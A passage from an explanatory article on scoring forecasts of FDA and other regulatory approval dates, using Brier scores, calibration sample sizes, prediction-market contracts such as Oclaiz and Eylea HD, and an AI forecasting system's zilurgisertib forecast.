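|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | −2.30 |
| Optimistic forecast | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | −2.81 |

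The optimistic forecaster scores better when only the cleared device is counted, but worse once the pending device is included. The FDA may also refuse a device, so a forecast needs a probability for that outcome too. The method also assumes that the scoring date is unrelated to any device's prospects.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% every time, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 80%. The usual standard for a test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The number of questions needed is then:

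n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)², or about 85

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With 85 questions, a calibrated forecaster would expect eight or nine failures, and the critic could reject the 90% claim if there were 14 or more. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 316 questions.

The questions also have to be independent, and drug approvals often aren't, because one factory may make several drugs. If each factory made five of the 85 drugs, and outcomes at the same factory had a correlation of 0.5, the 85 drugs would count as only about 28 independent questions. Questions about different deadlines for the same drug aren't independent either.

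No widely cited set of scored approval-date forecasts is close to this size, whether from betting markets, expert panels or forecasting groups such as Metaculus and Good Judgment. Such a set may exist in private. Banks and drug companies estimate a drug's chances themselves but usually keep the estimates private, according to PharmaVoice. The public cases can show what kinds of errors forecasters make, but not how often.

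### The Oclaiz contract

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 82 cents suggests a probability of about 82%. Benzinga's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that a contract on the approval of Oclaiz, a drug for the hormonal disorder acromegaly, was priced at 82 cents before it fell to zero overnight on 10 June 2026. The FDA had sent a letter refusing to approve the drug. Its maker, Camurus (2026), said the letter concerned observations from a September 2024 inspection of an outside manufacturer, which had to be resolved before approval.

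An 82% forecast leaves almost a one in five chance of failure, though Benzinga presents this as the collapse of a near-certainty. The forecast's Brier score was poor, at 0.67. Any error was in the chance of approval rather than the date, since the FDA did make a decision.

What traders already knew is a better basis for criticizing the price than the outcome is. Similar deficiencies had blocked approval in 2024, according to Narasimha Chari and Santhosh (2026), in *Camurus' hormone disorder drug expected to be approved in 2027*, so traders knew that the factory had been a problem, though they may not have known whether the manufacturer had fixed it. Benzinga also cites an analysis by Polymarket in which factory problems caused seven of the nine refusals among its resolved drug contracts. Manufacturing problems accounted for 40% of all the FDA's refusals in 2025, and at that rate they would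 cause seven or more refusals out of nine only about 2.5% of the time. Perhaps traders bet mostly on drugs with good trial results, so the factory is the main remaining risk. Whether or not that is the explanation, a forecaster should check the inspection record before rereading the trial data.

On 30 June the FDA refused to approve a drug from Unicycive Therapeutics for the second time, citing the same deficiencies at an outside manufacturer, and the price of another Polymarket contract fell to zero. This contract was also on whether the drug would be approved. Benzinga doesn't give the contract's price before the decision, so the forecast can't be scored.

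After the Oclaiz refusal, Wall Street analysts moved their expected approval date to 2027. In July Camurus (2026) announced that the FDA had accepted its new application and set a goal date of 18 December 2026. The FDA usually allows six months for a larger resubmission, so the company must have refiled around 18 June, about a week after the refusal. If approval comes on the goal date, the analysts will have been too pessimistic, and the traders, who were wrong about the June decision, will have been right that the drug was approvable.

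### When a surprise counts against a forecaster

Kalshi, a rival prediction market, faced a similar embarrassment in August 2026. It and Polymarket had both given Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin primary, which she lost by less than half a percentage point. One of Kalshi's founders wrote that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

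The founder was right that one surprise doesn't prove miscalibration, but it can be evidence of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a market is overconfident, so that its 95% favourites lose 20% of the time instead of 5%. After one favourite loses, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the market is overconfident from 20% to 50%. The Oclaiz refusal is weaker evidence because the price was lower. If an overconfident market's 82% contracts fail 40% of the time instead of 18%, one failure raises the chance of overconfidence from 20% to only 36%.

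Even these figures are too high if someone chose the case because it was a surprise. If 100 independent contracts each really have a 95% chance, there is a 99% chance that at least one fails, and journalists will write about that one. Grigera Naón's article mentions two more failed election favourites, each priced at about 75%. How damaging the three misses are depends on how many other favourites won.

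For a fair test, analysts therefore have to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. For drug approvals, an analyst could take every contract with a goal date in a particular year and record its price exactly one week before that date. After every deadline had passed, the analyst would count the failures at each price level. With 85 independent contracts priced at about 90%, 14 or more failures would suggest the prices were too high, three or fewer would suggest they were too low, and anything in between would be consistent with good calibration. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a 2026 study of calibration by subject area, makes this easier because it comes with public code and data from Kalshi and Polymarket.

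A market's score depends heavily on when the analyst records the price. In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether the FDA would approve new uses of the eye drug Eylea HD by 31 August. In the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks these contracts, "no" cost 99.9 cents. If the answer was "no", a Brier score based on that price would be almost perfect, but readers could learn little from it about what traders believed a month earlier.

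Prices in small markets also may not reflect what most informed people think, because a single person's trade can move the price. According to Struct, the Eylea HD contract had only 80 traders and a total volume of about $7,000, and a contract on Unicycive's drug had 71 traders and about $5,000.

### Contracts that ask different questions

The Eylea HD contract shows how much a contract's price depends on its wording. It covered approval for both a new eye condition and a more frequent dosing schedule, so approval of only one by the deadline might not have satisfied it. An extended goal date didn't count as approval, and a refusal settled the contract as "no" immediately, even if the company could fix the problem and reapply.

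Solflare's *Will the FDA approve camizestrant for advanced breast cancer?* has a different rule. A refusal before 1 January 2028 resolves the contract to "no" unless the FDA later approves the drug. The same beliefs should therefore produce different prices under the two rules. If a drug has an 81% chance of approval in its first review cycle and another 9% in a second, a contract that ends at the first refusal is worth 81 cents, while one that stays open through the second cycle is worth 90 cents. Someone who read the 90 cents as the chance of approval on the goal date would be misreading the contract's terms, even if the market's estimate was perfect.

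Kalshi started its own drug contracts in July 2026 with the data company AppliedXL, and Benzinga counted 13 at the launch. Each relies on a public document chosen in advance, such as an FDA approval letter. One example, from Steptoe, is whether the FDA will approve Gilead's multiple myeloma treatment by the end of 2026. By August users could also bet on the approval dates of a weight-loss drug and a breast cancer drug, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*. Contracts with different deadlines could together provide a complete date forecast, which an analyst could score with the CRPS.

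Kalshi's contracts do not seem to have any published scores yet, and 13 contracts would be too few to judge their accuracy. If all 13 were priced at 90%, at least four would have to fail to cast serious doubt on that figure. If the true success rate were 80%, four or more would fail only about a quarter of the time.

Kalshi argues that its prices will give patients, doctors and investors a public estimate that changes with the news. Critics worry about leaks and about trial staff having a financial reason to interfere. David Tsai, who runs clinical trials at a biotech company, told PharmaVoice that more than 100 people can be involved in one trial. Kalshi's safeguards include employment checks, and it lists only late-stage trials that have finished enrolling. Listing only these trials may also limit how much information the prices add, since many people already follow them closely, according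 to PharmaVoice. Trading by insiders could make the prices more accurate, but tampering with a trial to win a bet would change the outcome being forecast.

### An AI system's forecast of an FDA decision

Chen and colleagues give a detailed example of an AI system forecasting an FDA decision. The drug was zilurgisertib, for a rare disease in which bone grows where it shouldn't, and the FDA's goal date for a decision was Saturday, 26 September 2026. The system had to forecast what FDA outcome would be public by 10:30 p.m. Eastern time the day before. In its main trial, the drug had missed the primary goal but greatly reduced the volume of new bone growth.

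On 24 September the system, called Branchus, separated the FDA's decision from its announcement:

| Outcome | Chance that the FDA chooses it | Chance that it is public in time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 57% | 90% | 51% |
| Refusal | 39% | 45% | 18% |
| Extension | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Nothing public | | | 30% |

The figures in the third column came largely from earlier reviews with weekend goal dates. In those reviews, all six approvals were public by the Friday, but only two of six refusals were. By the system's numbers, if nothing had been public at the cutoff, the chance of a refusal would have risen from 39% to 71%. This puts a number on the argument that silence after a goal date is a bad sign, though it is based on only 12 past cases.

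The FDA approved the drug, and the company announced it at 7 p.m. on the Friday, three and a half hours before the cutoff. The forecast scores 0.36 on the version of the Brier score that adds up all four answers, compared with 0.75 for giving each answer 25%. The forecast had given approval the highest probability, and neither the date nor the wording caused an error.

Two modified versions of the system put the probability of approval at 56% and 55%. The version that gave 56% used written guidance that the researchers' software had drawn from an earlier attempt at the same question, so its improvement is not an independent test. It would generally take nearly 800 questions to establish that events happen 56% of the time rather than 51%.

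The researchers also chose this example for their paper, so it illustrates a method well but is poor evidence of accuracy. For the 2026 Nobel Prizes, they published forecasts before each announcement, so nobody could select only the successes afterward. Every forecaster they compared for the physics and peace prizes, including Branchus and, where available, the Kalshi market, scored worse than a forecast that named nobody.

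The system has a better record on everyday questions. It ranked first for three weeks on FutureX, a weekly forecasting benchmark, and got 72% to 73% of multiple-choice questions right in the researchers' own tests. The questions in those tests covered many subjects and were mostly about the next day. Forecasting an FDA decision is much easier a day before the deadline than when a company files, so none of these results shows how well AI can predict approval dates months ahead.

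### Targets and promises

Most published approval dates come without probabilities. They include the FDA's goal dates and total-time goals, the filing dates that companies give the EMA, and executives' hopes. Most predictions that staff cuts would slow the FDA also had no numbers. It makes more sense to record how often similar targets are met and use that rate as the probability next time. Scoring a target as a 100% forecast would be unfair, because nobody claimed certainty.

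KalVista's drug sebetralstat shows how a forecast can be wrong only about the date. When KalVista (2025) announced that the FDA would miss its goal date of 17 June 2025, it added that the agency expected to decide within about four weeks. BioWorld reported the approval on 7 July. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of approval by 17 June would have a Brier score of 0.81, while the same forecast for the end of July would score 0.01. The FDA's revised estimate was right, which is a reason to give a specific update from the agency more weight than the original target.

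In September 2024, Tesla's AI team posted a roadmap that scheduled the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, for release in Europe and China in the first quarter of 2025, "pending regulatory approval". The quarter ended without an approval in Europe, so that date was wrong. The roadmap is still hard to score, because the date depended on approval and Tesla didn't say how likely approval was.

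The Chinese date is harder to judge because "Full Self-Driving in China" could mean some of the features or all of them. Tesla released some city-street driving features there in February 2025, within the period it had given. But in November its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company had only partial approval in China and hoped for full approval in February or March 2026.

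Also in November 2025, Tesla said that the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had committed to approving the software in February 2026. The RDW said only that Tesla was expected to show in February that the software met the requirements. Tesla had presented the date for its own evidence as the date for the regulator's decision. Forecasters would make a similar timing error if they assumed that a 510(k) filed in March would be cleared by June because the FDA has a 90-day goal. They can avoid such errors by checking the regulator's own statements before they use a company's date.
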